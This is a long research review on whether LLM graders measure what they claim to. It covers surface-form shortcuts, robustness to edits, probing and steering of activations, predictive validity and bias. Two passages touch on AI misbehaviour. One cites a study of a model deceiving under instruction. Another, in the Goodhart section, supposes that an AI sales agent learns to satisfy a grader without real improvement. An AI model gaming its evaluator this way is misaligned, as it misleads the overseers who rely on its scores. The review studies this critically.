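| RM-Bench | The way the developers built each pair | 54.7% |

Chen and colleagues say the range of 55% to 67% covers five test sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers and has no comparable figure.

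This problem is hard to remove. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench's developers limited the length of the better answers to keep graders from doing well by favouring long ones. As a result, the shorter answer is the better one in 59.7% of pairs, and a grader can do well by favouring short answers. RM-Bench, whose developers included every pair in three styles, came closest to chance.

A grader that agrees with 67% of MT-Bench's labels has therefore done no better than a program that can't distinguish true answers from false ones, so the relevant baseline is 67%, not 50%. Chen and colleagues propose reporting the gap between this baseline and the rate at which people agree with the labels, which they call "validation power". If people agreed with 80% of the labels in a set like MT-Bench, a grader would have only 13 percentage points in which to show that it responds to anything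 beyond surface form. In the worst case they examined, a collection that some of them had built earlier, the surface predictors got 99.6% of the labels right, so agreement with those labels is no evidence of validity.

The labels may still be correct. Longer answers are sometimes better because they explain more, and a good grader would then rightly agree with the surface predictor. Short sequences of characters also include many whole words, so the third predictor had some information about content. These results weaken agreement as evidence that a grader measures the right thing, but they don't show that any particular grader relies on surface form. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether better labels would have revealed the low sensitivity they found.

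### Padding, misspelling and off-topic answers

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, obtained more encouraging results with a situational judgement test, in which people read about a situation and say what they would do. In one question, two friends leading a group project disagree about how strict the schedule should be. The test measures skills such as collaboration, so spelling and style should not affect the score.

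The scoring system uses models from the GPT-5 series to check each answer for specific features, such as a way of resolving the conflict. A regression trained on human ratings then combines these features into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan edited 545 answers in several ways and scored them again. In the table, Cohen's d is the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

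| Edit | Average score (originally 3.11) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Add a summary of the situation | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Add a stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Alter 30% of the characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Alter 40% of the characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Use an answer to another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
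| Use an answer to a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Adding the summary of the situation made answers 77% longer on average but did not affect the average score. Misspelling hardly mattered until the text became almost unreadable. In one example with 30% of characters altered, "results indicate" became "esflts indicape". Repeating the answer lowered the score, which is strictly a failure of invariance, but students gain nothing from the repetition. By contrast, Ravindran and Choi found that a fine-tuned DeBERTa essay scorer was highly susceptible to duplicated text (*Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, 2025). Walsh and Ivan report that scores in that study changed by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

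Style had some effect on the system's scores. When GPT-5 mini rewrote the answers at different reading levels, the average score rose from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex. Walsh and Ivan emphasise that versions up to about six school grades apart received similar scores, but the full range was ten grades. The simplest versions were about a fifth shorter than the originals, so they may have lost some content. One stock phrase raised the average score by 0.17 points, and nobody has tested how much a student could gain by memorising several.

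Off-topic answers lost a lot of marks, as they should, but most did not get the lowest possible score of 1. That score went to 35% of the answers about a different skill and 13% of those about the same skill.

All these figures are averages, which can hide changes in individual scores. If padding raised half the scores and lowered the other half by a point each, the average would stay the same even though every score changed. The published averages are therefore not enough to calculate S.

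### How both results can be true

The two studies mostly agree about invariance. Chen and colleagues found that LLMs usually gave the same verdict when only the surface changed. Walsh and Ivan found that average scores usually stayed the same too, including with padding, which Chen and colleagues had to leave out.

The two studies differ in how much they changed the construct. Walsh and Ivan replaced the whole answer, while Chen and colleagues often changed only a word or two. A grader can easily notice that an answer is about the wrong situation and still overlook a missing "may". A closer comparison would require small changes to the content of the situational judgement answers, such as having the project leaders announce the schedule to the group instead of asking for its views. Walsh and Ivan did not test edits like this.

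The scoring systems differ as well. Walsh and Ivan's system looks for features chosen for each skill, which may leave less room for style to influence the score. It also uses newer models than some of those in the other experiment. But they evaluated only this system, on one test, so it is unclear whether its design or its models made it robust. Walsh and Ivan both work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test.

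## What does a model represent internally while it grades?

The numbers an LLM computes while grading a text often contain information about the text's quality that the LLM's score leaves out. In two LLMs that graded news summaries, this information usually predicted experts' ratings better than the LLMs' own scores did. But an LLM can contain information without using it, and experiments that changed these numbers haven't yet shown whether LLMs assess a rubric's criteria separately.

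"Internal" can refer to the structure of a set of scores or to the computation that produces them. The structure is the pattern among the scores, such as halo in the scores for separate criteria, and anyone who has the scores can study it. Studying the computation requires access to the model, because the same scores can come from different computations. For example, the LLM that gave 4, 4, 4 to the essay about the main street may have computed only one overall impression. Or it may have distinguished the weak evidence from the strong argument at some stage and lost the difference by the time it wrote the scores.

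### Probes and steering

An LLM processes a text in layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict some property, such as the human score, from these activations:

predicted score = constant + w<sub>1</sub> × h<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> × h<sub>2</sub> + …

Here each h is an activation and each w is a weight that the probe learns. Training the probe doesn't change the LLM. If the probe predicts well for texts it wasn't trained on, the property is "decodable" from the activations.

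Steering changes the activations while the LLM is running. Researchers choose a direction, which is a list with one number for each activation, and add it:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

They then check whether the score changes.

Suppose one activation tracks an essay's argument and another tracks its language, but the LLM computes its score only from the second. A probe could predict the argument's quality perfectly from the first activation. Steering that activation would leave the score unchanged, which would show that the LLM does not use the first activation to compute the score.

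### Human scores in the activations of 25 models

Huang and colleagues used both methods on 25 open-weight models with 0.13 to 10.3 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. All were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The models graded 75 responses to BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. Human raters had already given each response an overall score.

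For each model, layer and task, Huang and colleagues recorded the activations at the point where the model would write its score. They trained a probe on all the responses but one, predicted the human score for the one left out, and repeated this for every response. The table shows R², the share of variance in the human scores that the probe explained, at each model's best layer.

| Task | Responses | Average length | Average R² | Models above chance |
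|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 21 | 47 words | 0.43 | 9 of 25 |
| Emails | 24 | 117 words | 0.63 | 22 of 25 |
| Essays | 30 | 214 words | 0.77 | 25 of 25 |

Choosing the best layer inflates R². Huang and colleagues therefore also shuffled the human scores 1,000 times to see how well a probe could do by chance, and corrected for the number of layers. The last column uses this stricter test. But shuffling can't show what information the probe used. If better essays were also longer, a probe that used only length would pass.

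Probes give similar results on other essays. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven of the eight ASAP essay tasks and tested them on the eighth. With Qwen3-8B, the QWK between the probes' predictions and human overall scores averaged 0.71, although they used the test essays to choose which part of the model to probe. When they gave Llama 2 7B only the essays, without the question or any instruction to evaluate, the average QWK fell from 0.65 to 0.53. Much of the information that predicts human scores was therefore present without a request for a grade.

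### Why decodable information may go unused

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe can read information left over from earlier processing that nothing later in the model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found an example in a model that counts objects in images. They copied activations from an image with two objects into the model while it processed an image with one. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the activations for the parts of the image containing objects, but replacing those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, yet replacing the activations did change the answer. Low probe accuracy is therefore not proof that a model doesn't use the information.

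The same gap exists in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 2 9B while it judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Only about 12% of the features that a truth probe relied on most were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 of these shared features changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

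In the BESTEP study, the information about human scores usually faded towards the last layer. The probe's R² there was typically a third lower than at its peak, and in 14 of the 75 model-task combinations the probe did worse than guessing the average score. The models' own scores had a median correlation of only 0.41 with the human scores. The models may have computed something close to the human score without using it, but a probe trained on human scores can also combine information that the model itself never combines.

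### Steering one criterion at a time

Huang and colleagues looked for directions for separate criteria, starting with 26 highly rated responses. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each response four times, making it worse on a different criterion each time and keeping the rest as similar as possible. In one grammar version, "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give". Two trained graders, who knew that each rewrite was worse on one criterion, identified the right one in all 104 cases. This shows that the damage was recognisable, but it doesn't rule out other changes, and one of the misspelled versions had also lost its capital letters.

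The direction for a criterion is the average activation for the original responses minus the average for the damaged ones. Each direction came from only 5, 9 or 12 pairs of texts, so it is noisy. Huang and colleagues compared directions using cosine similarity, corrected for this noise, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Argument relevance and grammar had a similarity of −0.10, cohesion and grammar 0.39, and cohesion and vocabulary 0.61. In the emails and essays, a criterion's direction was usually more like its own direction in other tasks than like those of other criteria in the same task. In the short answers the reverse was true, and the directions for grammar and spelling were indistinguishable.

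Huang and colleagues then steered the models as they graded the damaged responses, and measured the expected overall score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the model gives to each. For five of the six criteria, adding the direction for that criterion raised this score by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average. The direction for argument relevance had no detectable effect.

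The choice of direction hardly mattered. If a response had damaged grammar, adding the vocabulary direction raised its score about as much as adding the grammar direction. The matching direction's advantage was 0.007 points, about 2% of its typical effect, and it was also about 2% in the seven models that agreed best with the human raters. Noise may have hidden part of the advantage, since it was larger for the quarter of directions that Huang and colleagues had measured most reliably (0.67 points for matching directions against 0.61 for others).

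Huang and colleagues conclude that the criteria share one control rather than having separate ones. But a grader that kept its criteria separate could give the same result. Suppose an LLM assesses grammar and vocabulary independently and averages the two scores. A response with damaged grammar gets 2 for grammar and 5 for vocabulary, which averages to 3.5. Raising either score by one point raises the average to 4, so the direction that matches the damaged criterion has no advantage over the other.

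One of their checks has the same weakness. When they removed the component shared by all the directions for a task, what was left raised the score no more than a random push did. In the invented LLM, removing the average of the two directions would leave a push that raises one criterion and lowers the other, so the overall score wouldn't change either. A better test would ask the model for separate grammar and vocabulary scores and check whether the grammar direction moves the grammar score more.

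A shared control might also have little to do with quality. Huang and colleagues took the activations from the point where the model was about to write a number, so each direction may partly represent "write a higher number". Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found a similar effect in multiple-choice questions about social norms. They built a direction towards the answer "expected" when its letter was C, then changed which letters stood for which answers. Steering still favoured C more than the new letter for "expected". On a different set of questions, the effect depended more on the answer's meaning than on its letter.

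Steering can also change how severely a model grades. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) steered three LLMs along character traits while they scored short answers by simulated students. Steering gpt-oss-20b away from "evil" raised its average score for the same answers by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. For two Qwen3 models, no trait changed the average by more than about 0.03. A steering direction can therefore raise scores without representing any quality in the rubric.

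The pushes may also be unnaturally strong. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that a steering vector had almost no effect when it was as large as the changes that occur naturally in the model, and worked only when it was much larger. The strongest pushes in the BESTEP study were half the typical size of the activations.

The direction that the probe used to predict human scores raised the models' scores less than the criterion directions did, and the spelling and punctuation direction raised them most. Huang and colleagues take this as a hint that the models' scores depend more on surface features than on the information about quality that the probe found, which fits the concern that LLMs reward surface language. They tested only one prompt and no instruction-tuned models, so graders in use may behave differently.

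### Experts, crowd workers and LLMs on the same summaries

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models that people might use as graders. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B scored the same 1,600 news summaries that Cong and colleagues had used, with a separate prompt for each of the four criteria. The reference was the median of the three experts' ratings.

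The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The last column is the average alpha between pairs of criteria within the same source, so a high value means the source gave similar scores on all four criteria. The experts' figures for the individual criteria measure each expert's agreement with the median of the other two.

| Source of scores | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Between criteria |
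|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Crowd workers | 0.02 | −0.35 | −0.39 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.52 | 0.65 | −0.38 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.56 | 0.55 | −0.19 | 0.51 | 0.06 |

On coherence, consistency and relevance, both LLMs agreed with the experts far more closely than the crowd did. Their agreement figures for relevance were even higher than the experts' own, but the LLMs had an advantage because they were compared with the median of three ratings, which is less noisy than the median of two used for the experts.

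The figures for fluency are negative largely because the LLMs graded more harshly than the experts. The median expert rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and Gemma gave the same score as the experts to only 13% of all summaries. Before rounding, both LLMs' scores still had a modest positive rank correlation with the experts' (Kendall's τ of 0.25 and 0.30). The summaries were entirely in lower case, and the LLMs may have followed the rubric's instruction to penalise capitalisation errors more literally than the experts did.

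The LLMs also grouped the criteria differently from the experts. The experts' ratings grouped coherence with relevance (0.52) and consistency with fluency (0.43), and every other pair was slightly negative. For the crowd workers, every pair was positive, from 0.36 to 0.57. Gemma's closest pair was coherence and fluency (0.53), which was slightly negative for the experts. Its most distant pair was consistency and fluency (−0.42), which the experts' ratings grouped together. Qwen separated consistency from the other three criteria.

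Alpha also falls when two sets of scores have different averages, so the apparent difference in structure behind this good match may reflect only those averages. The experts rated about 90% of the summaries 4 or 5 for both consistency and fluency, compared with 69% for relevance and 49% for coherence, so their two groups could simply be the criteria with high averages and those with lower ones. Gemma's −0.42 could likewise come from giving high scores for consistency and low ones for fluency. Correlations between the criteria would show whether the experts' scores and Gemma's also differ in how they rise and fall together.

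### What the summary scores left out

Haldar and colleagues also recorded the activations just before each LLM gave its score and used sparse autoencoders to turn them into features. Using 1,280 of the summaries, they identified between 42 and 87 features for each criterion and model that were active more often for summaries the experts had rated highly or for those they had rated poorly. They then trained a probe to predict the expert rating from these features and tested it on the other 320 summaries.

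The probe had an advantage because it learned from expert ratings, which the LLMs had never seen. Haldar and colleagues therefore trained another model on the same ratings, using only the probabilities each LLM assigned to the scores 1 to 5 as input. The table compares all three on the 320 summaries.

| Criterion | Gemma: own score | Gemma: trained on probabilities | Gemma: probe | Qwen: own score | Qwen: trained on probabilities | Qwen: probe |
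|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.38 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The probe beat the LLM's own score in seven of eight cases, although the two differences for relevance could be due to chance. Training on the probabilities removed most of the gap for fluency, as expected if severity was the main problem, but the probe still did better. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found that probes recovered information about answer quality that was missing from the output probabilities.

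So the activations contained information about summary quality that the scores did not. It is less certain that the LLMs had already computed a better assessment than the one they output. The probe could combine dozens of features to best fit the experts' ratings, while the comparison model had only five probabilities. The training and test summaries also shared articles and came from the same 16 summarisation systems, so the probe's predictions may partly reflect which system wrote each summary. Simple surface cues are an unlikely explanation, because a probe using 13 of them, such as length and punctuation, reached at most 0.14.

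The features differed between criteria. When Haldar and colleagues selected them twice for the same criterion, using different halves of the training summaries, the two sets overlapped by 86% for Gemma and 83% for Qwen. Sets for different criteria overlapped by 62% for Gemma and 40% for Qwen. In Gemma, coherence and relevance had the most similar features, but coherence and fluency had the most similar scores. So the similarity between an LLM's scores on two criteria can be a poor guide to how similarly it represents them internally.

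It is unclear what the features represent. An LLM had written descriptions for most of Gemma's features, and the largest identifiable group of descriptions concerned numbers or quantities. Few were about judging a summary. Haldar and colleagues did not steer the features, so they can't say whether the LLMs used them when scoring.

### From the text to the score

Part of the loss may happen when an LLM turns its judgment into an answer. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) describes a case in which Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two sentences at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The study covered five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on tasks such as judging grammar, comparing sentences and rating reviews.

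In one test, Feldhus and colleagues copied activations from a prompt that called for a rating of 5 into a yes-or-no prompt that would otherwise get a negative answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this made the answer positive in at least 99% of pairs on four of the five tasks. In the other models, the figure ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the task. They argue that the models compute one judgment and that a separate, less reliable stage turns it into the requested format. They acknowledge that the many failed transfers could also mean that some models judge differently for each format.

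Another experiment by Feldhus and colleagues comes closer to showing that the quality of a text affects its score, as Borsboom's causal view of validity requires. They took pairs of similar prompts that should receive different ratings and replaced some of the model's activations for one prompt with those for the other. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, changing at most 200 connections inside the model accounted for nearly all of the difference in rating. Unlike a steering direction scaled up by the researchers, these activations came from the model's normal processing of a real text. The experiment shows which connections carry a difference between texts to the rating, but that difference could still be something that is only correlated with quality.

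For the essay about the main street, a researcher could add the missing sources, record how the LLM's activations change, and copy only that change into the LLM while it grades the original essay. If this raised the evidence score without changing the scores for argument and language, and adding irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect, it would be good evidence that the evidence score measures what it is meant to. Probes alone can show only that the LLM had the information it needed.

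Researchers can't run the same test on the teacher, so even if they found that an LLM merges the criteria internally, they couldn't tell whether she does too. They would have to compare the LLM and the teacher by their scores and by how they respond to edited essays.

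## Does a different structure matter if the scores are right?

A different structure doesn't matter for some uses. A college that only wants to forecast first-year grades, for example, can use any score that forecasts them well. The structure matters when someone acts on the separate scores, grades different people or tasks, or rewards students or AI systems for scoring highly. It can matter even for prediction alone, because only some criteria are related to the outcome.

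### The case for judging by results

An admissions officer who sees only a total of 12 cannot tell whether it came from scores of 5, 2 and 5 or 4, 4 and 4. It is also hard to say what would be gained by having an LLM weigh the criteria as human graders do, since the five markers of the Durham physics essays hardly agreed on which scripts were better.

Psychologists had a similar argument long before LLMs. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions about people with those of a formula. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the formula did at least as well in every one. They later reviewed 136 studies, treating any difference smaller than about 60% versus 50% correct predictions as a tie. The formula did better in 64 studies, the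 experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were ties. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more.

The advantage of formulas over expert judgement varies in size. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 25 samples from hiring and admissions. Formulas correlated 0.44 with later job performance, and expert judgements 0.28. For students' grades, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.48. For other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree, they were almost the same (0.47 and 0.46).

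Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the rules of the comparison almost guarantee this result. His argument has four steps:

1. Put everyone with the same data into one group.
2. Let q be the share of the group for whom the outcome occurs, such as passing next year's course.
3. A rule that sees only these data has to give everyone in the group the same prediction, p.
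4. If the penalty is the squared error, the average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q.

Suppose 70% of the students with a certain set of marks pass. A formula that predicts 0.7 for each of them has an average squared error of 0.21, while a teacher who predicts 0.9 for each has an average of 0.25. She can beat the formula only if she knows something that isn't in the data. Meehl's example of such knowledge was that a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that experts notice such things, but he wanted someone to count how often they are right when they claim an exception.

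By this reasoning, it doesn't matter how an LLM arrives at its totals. Only its record of predictions counts.

### How far the argument covers LLM graders

In Meehl's studies, the formula and the expert both tried to predict an independent outcome, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. Most studies of LLM graders use the experts' scores as the outcome, so any disagreement counts as the LLM's mistake and it can't beat the experts. Meehl's results therefore support LLM graders only where someone has tested both the LLM and the experts against an independent outcome.

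An LLM is also a different kind of procedure from most of these formulas. Grove and Meehl count any program with exactly reproducible results as mechanical, so an LLM that always gave the same essay the same score would qualify. But Recht distinguishes mechanical rules from the subset that are actuarial, which rely on how often an outcome has occurred in the past. A prompted LLM is not actuarial unless someone has fitted its scores to students' later results. When it reads an essay and returns a total, it is more like an expert forming an overall impression, though its scores are usually more repeatable.

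The formulas also needed separate pieces of information to combine. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study in which a scale combined 30 ratings of patients with schizophrenia to predict the results of electroshock therapy. Some of the ratings were vague clinical impressions, and the researcher chose the weights by judgement. Across the 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%.

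Kuncel and colleagues conclude, as Dawes did, that people collect information better than they combine it. For grading, this suggests having a teacher or an LLM score each criterion and using a formula to calculate the total. If the weights must add up to 3, changing them can change the total for the teacher's 5, 2, 5, but the LLM's 4, 4, 4 always gives 12. Someone who cares only about prediction may therefore still want a grader that distinguishes between criteria.

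### Purchases as the outcome

A later outcome is a fairer test than expert scores because it favours neither the human way of weighing criteria nor the LLM's. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used purchases as the outcome, on a Chinese matchmaking platform where parents look for partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations between parents and human sales agents on seven criteria. In 25 of them, the parent had bought a subscription.

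| Score | Rank correlation with purchase |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing (when to press on and when to pause) | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Remembering the conversation so far | 0.02 |
| Weighted total of all seven | 0.27 |

Only the first two correlations remained significant after a correction for testing seven criteria. The total had a weaker correlation than either. Raising pacing to 40% of the total and dropping memory increased the total's correlation to 0.35, which was no better than using only the score for how well the agent had found out what the customer needed. In a check that fitted the weights on three-quarters of the conversations and tested them on the rest, the average correlation was 0.29, compared with 0.18 for equal weights. Each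 test group had only 15 conversations, so that difference is very uncertain.

Chen and colleagues write that Claude scored memory accurately and that memory was unrelated to purchases. If so, a score can have construct validity as a measure of memory but no predictive validity for sales, and a human judge's scores on the same rubric would not predict sales either. But they had not yet compared Claude's scores with human experts' scores, and the 0.02 correlation between memory scores and purchases could also occur if the scores were inaccurate. In a sample this small, the true correlation could plausibly range from about −0.24 to 0.27.

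They also avoid the term "predictive validity", because Claude scored the same conversations in which customers were deciding whether to buy. A parent who was keen from the start may have made the agent's pacing look good. A purchase is not a neutral measure of quality either. In a set of 30 successful conversations, half were followed by signs that the customer had lost trust. An agent who pressured parents into subscriptions they regretted would look good by this standard, so someone still has to decide which outcome is worth predicting.

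### Trainee surgeons' responses

In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o scored 4,210 remarks that surgeons made to trainees during robot-assisted operations. It used six criteria that it had proposed after being given definitions of the outcomes and samples of the remarks. The outcomes, which people recorded separately, were how each trainee responded and whether the surgeon then approved.

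Kocielnik and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict these outcomes from the six scores. They measured its accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a remark that had the outcome above one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.50. The third column shows the AUROC of a model that used categories people had assigned to each remark's content.

| Outcome | Six GPT-4o scores | Human content categories | Both |
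|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee changes what they are doing | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Trainee acknowledges the remark aloud | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Surgeon approves of the response | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Surgeon disapproves | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o judges remarks better than people do, because the human categories describe what surgeons said and the six criteria mostly describe how they said it. A fairer test would also have people score all the remarks on the six criteria. Two trained raters did this for only 30 remarks, and their average scores agreed with GPT-4o's at a quadratically weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.54 to 0.79.

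Unlike many of the essay graders, GPT-4o gave scores that were only weakly related across criteria. The average absolute correlation was 0.26, and the highest was 0.63, between urgency and actionability (whether the remark gives the trainee a specific step to take). The criteria also predicted different responses. In the next table, a ratio above 1 means the response was more common after remarks that scored higher on the criterion.

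| Criterion | Trainee changes behaviour | Trainee acknowledges aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| Actionability | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| Urgency | 1.11 | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Clarity | 0.97 (not significant) | 1.13 |
| Encouragement | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Prompting reflection | 0.72 | 1.34 |

A single overall score would have hidden most of this. Trainees often answer remarks that prompt reflection, such as "so what does that tell you?", but less often change their behaviour immediately. That doesn't make such remarks bad teaching, and the study didn't measure long-term learning.

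The timeliness score also shows how a score can predict something without measuring the quality it is named after. Timely feedback comes during the trainee's action or soon after it. But GPT-4o had only the transcribed words, without the video or the surrounding events, so it had to guess the timing from the wording. The two human raters agreed less on timeliness than on any other criterion (0.44). The score still predicts changes in behaviour, perhaps because it picks up commands like "stop". A surgeon who responded to a low timeliness score by speaking sooner might therefore see no benefit.

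Kocielnik and colleagues also had Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-Next score the remarks. Both predicted changes in behaviour about as well as GPT-4o, with AUROCs of 0.73 against 0.74. But they agreed only moderately with GPT-4o on individual scores, with an average QWK of 0.53 for Mistral and 0.60 for Qwen. A hospital studying thousands of remarks could therefore use any of the three, but a surgeon reading the score for one remark could see a different score depending on the model.

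### Predicting education from children's essays

Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, tested prediction over a much longer period. At age 11, children in a British study of people born in 1958 wrote about 250 words on the theme "Imagine you are 25". Wolfram used an OpenAI language model to turn each essay into a list of numbers, added several hundred measures of vocabulary, spelling and style, and trained a statistical model to predict how much education the children would have by age 33.

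The essays explained 26% of the variance in education, and assessments by the children's teachers explained 29%. Combining the two added 7 percentage points to the teachers' figure. So a model using one short essay per child predicted education nearly as well as teachers who knew the child, and it captured information that their assessments had missed. This is good evidence that a model's scores can be useful for prediction without matching how teachers assess children.

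This result is weaker evidence for LLM grading, because nobody asked an LLM to assign a mark. The statistical model was trained on other children's actual education, so it was an actuarial rule of the kind Meehl favoured. It may also have used signs of family background. Parents' education alone explained 12% of the variance, and a child's idea of life at 25 probably reflects the adults she knows. Using family background to improve a forecast is legitimate, but using it in grading would lower a child's mark because of her parents' jobs.

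### Other students and other tasks

A model's scores can correlate with human scores across all students and still be misleading for some of them. The 2026 study *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* tested this by changing the style of students' answers. A Llama model and Qwen 2.5 72B consistently scored essays with informal language or non-native phrasing below the human scores, but style hardly affected their scores for mathematics answers. Some of the penalty for essays might be justified if the rubric assesses English language, but not if it assesses argument alone.

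The evidence on first languages is less clear. For *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on 480 essays from the TOEFL English test and had it score 12,100 others by native speakers of 11 languages. Trained raters had placed every essay in a low, medium or high band. Within each band, Gemma scored speakers of European languages higher than speakers of East Asian languages.

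Some of this difference would appear even with a perfect grader, because the bands are wide. The raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and 17% of the Japanese speakers'. The German speakers' medium essays are therefore probably nearer the top of their band than the Japanese speakers' are. If scores within each group follow a normal curve, these proportions imply that a perfect grader would score the German speakers' medium essays about a quarter of a point higher on the five-point scale. A gap well above that would suggest bias, but a firm test would need the raters' original scores, which are not public.

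An LLM's bias also has to be compared with the bias of the alternatives. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, found that LLMs and a traditional scoring program both differed from human raters on essays by English learners. The traditional program showed larger gaps overall, while the gaps for the LLMs were subtler. Replacing an older program with an LLM might therefore make a school's grading fairer, even if the LLM still treats some English learners differently.

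*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gave a third-grader's essay 1 point out of 2 when the prompt described the student as white and 0 when it described the student as Black. The difference may reflect racial bias, but this is only one pair of outputs, so random variation could also explain it. Repeating both prompts many times would show whether the student's stated race changed the average score.

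LLMs trained to score one task can score some new tasks well but not others. Gemma was trained on only two TOEFL essay topics, but it put 78% of the essays on eight new topics in the same band as the raters did, and no topic stood out. Calling every essay medium would have matched the raters on 54%. Hardy combined 890 results on ten short-answer questions for schoolchildren and reports that fine-tuned models transfer poorly from one question to another. This may be because the TOEFL topics share a rubric, whereas each short-answer question has its own correct answer. Hardy also found that how hard people found a question to score didn't predict how well LLMs scored it, so a school can't assume that an LLM will do well on the questions its teachers find easy to score.

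Kuncel and colleagues are less worried about changing circumstances. They cite Dawes's finding that linear formulas still predict well when their weights change, as long as no weight changes sign, and say that nobody has observed a sign change in hiring. But this protection depends partly on the cues staying correlated, and the LLM in the earlier essay example lost that protection when argument and language became unrelated.

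### Working towards the score

Students can weaken these correlations by learning what the grader rewards. If polished language raises the mark and a better argument doesn't, they have a reason to spend their time on polish. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In Walsh and Ivan's situational judgement test, for example, one stock phrase about being respectful raised the average score by 0.17 points on a five-point scale.

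Developers can do the same with AI systems. After their study, Chen and colleagues changed the instructions of the platform's AI sales agent to improve its pacing. They report that its pacing score rose from 1.60 to 2.70, but the lower figure comes from an earlier version of the rubric and a different set of conversations. With the same version of the rubric, the score rose only from 2.56 to 2.70. Nobody has tested whether the change increased sales. The correlation between pacing and purchases can't show whether it did, because an agent might learn to avoid whatever Claude penalises without getting any better at judging when a parent is ready to buy.

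### Errors that every copy shares

Averaging reduces error less when graders share the same quirks, as runs of one LLM do. If each score has an error with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two graders correlate c, the error of an average of n scores has a standard deviation of:

s × √(c + (1 − c) / n)

With s = 10 marks and c = 0, averaging five scores reduces the error to 4.5 marks. With c = 0.6, the error falls only to 8.2 marks, and adding more scores cannot bring it below 7.7.

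In the surgical study, two runs of GPT-4o had a QWK of 0.92 to 1.00 with each other on every criterion, far above their agreement with people. Averaging more runs would therefore have changed almost nothing. Different models can be more independent of each other, as Mistral and GPT-4o were, and Qwen and GPT-4o. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* found that five LLMs agreed moderately on the coherence and originality of 67 Italian essays but hardly at all on their relevance and feasibility. However, repeated runs of the same model also agreed poorly there, so the disagreement between models may be mostly noise.

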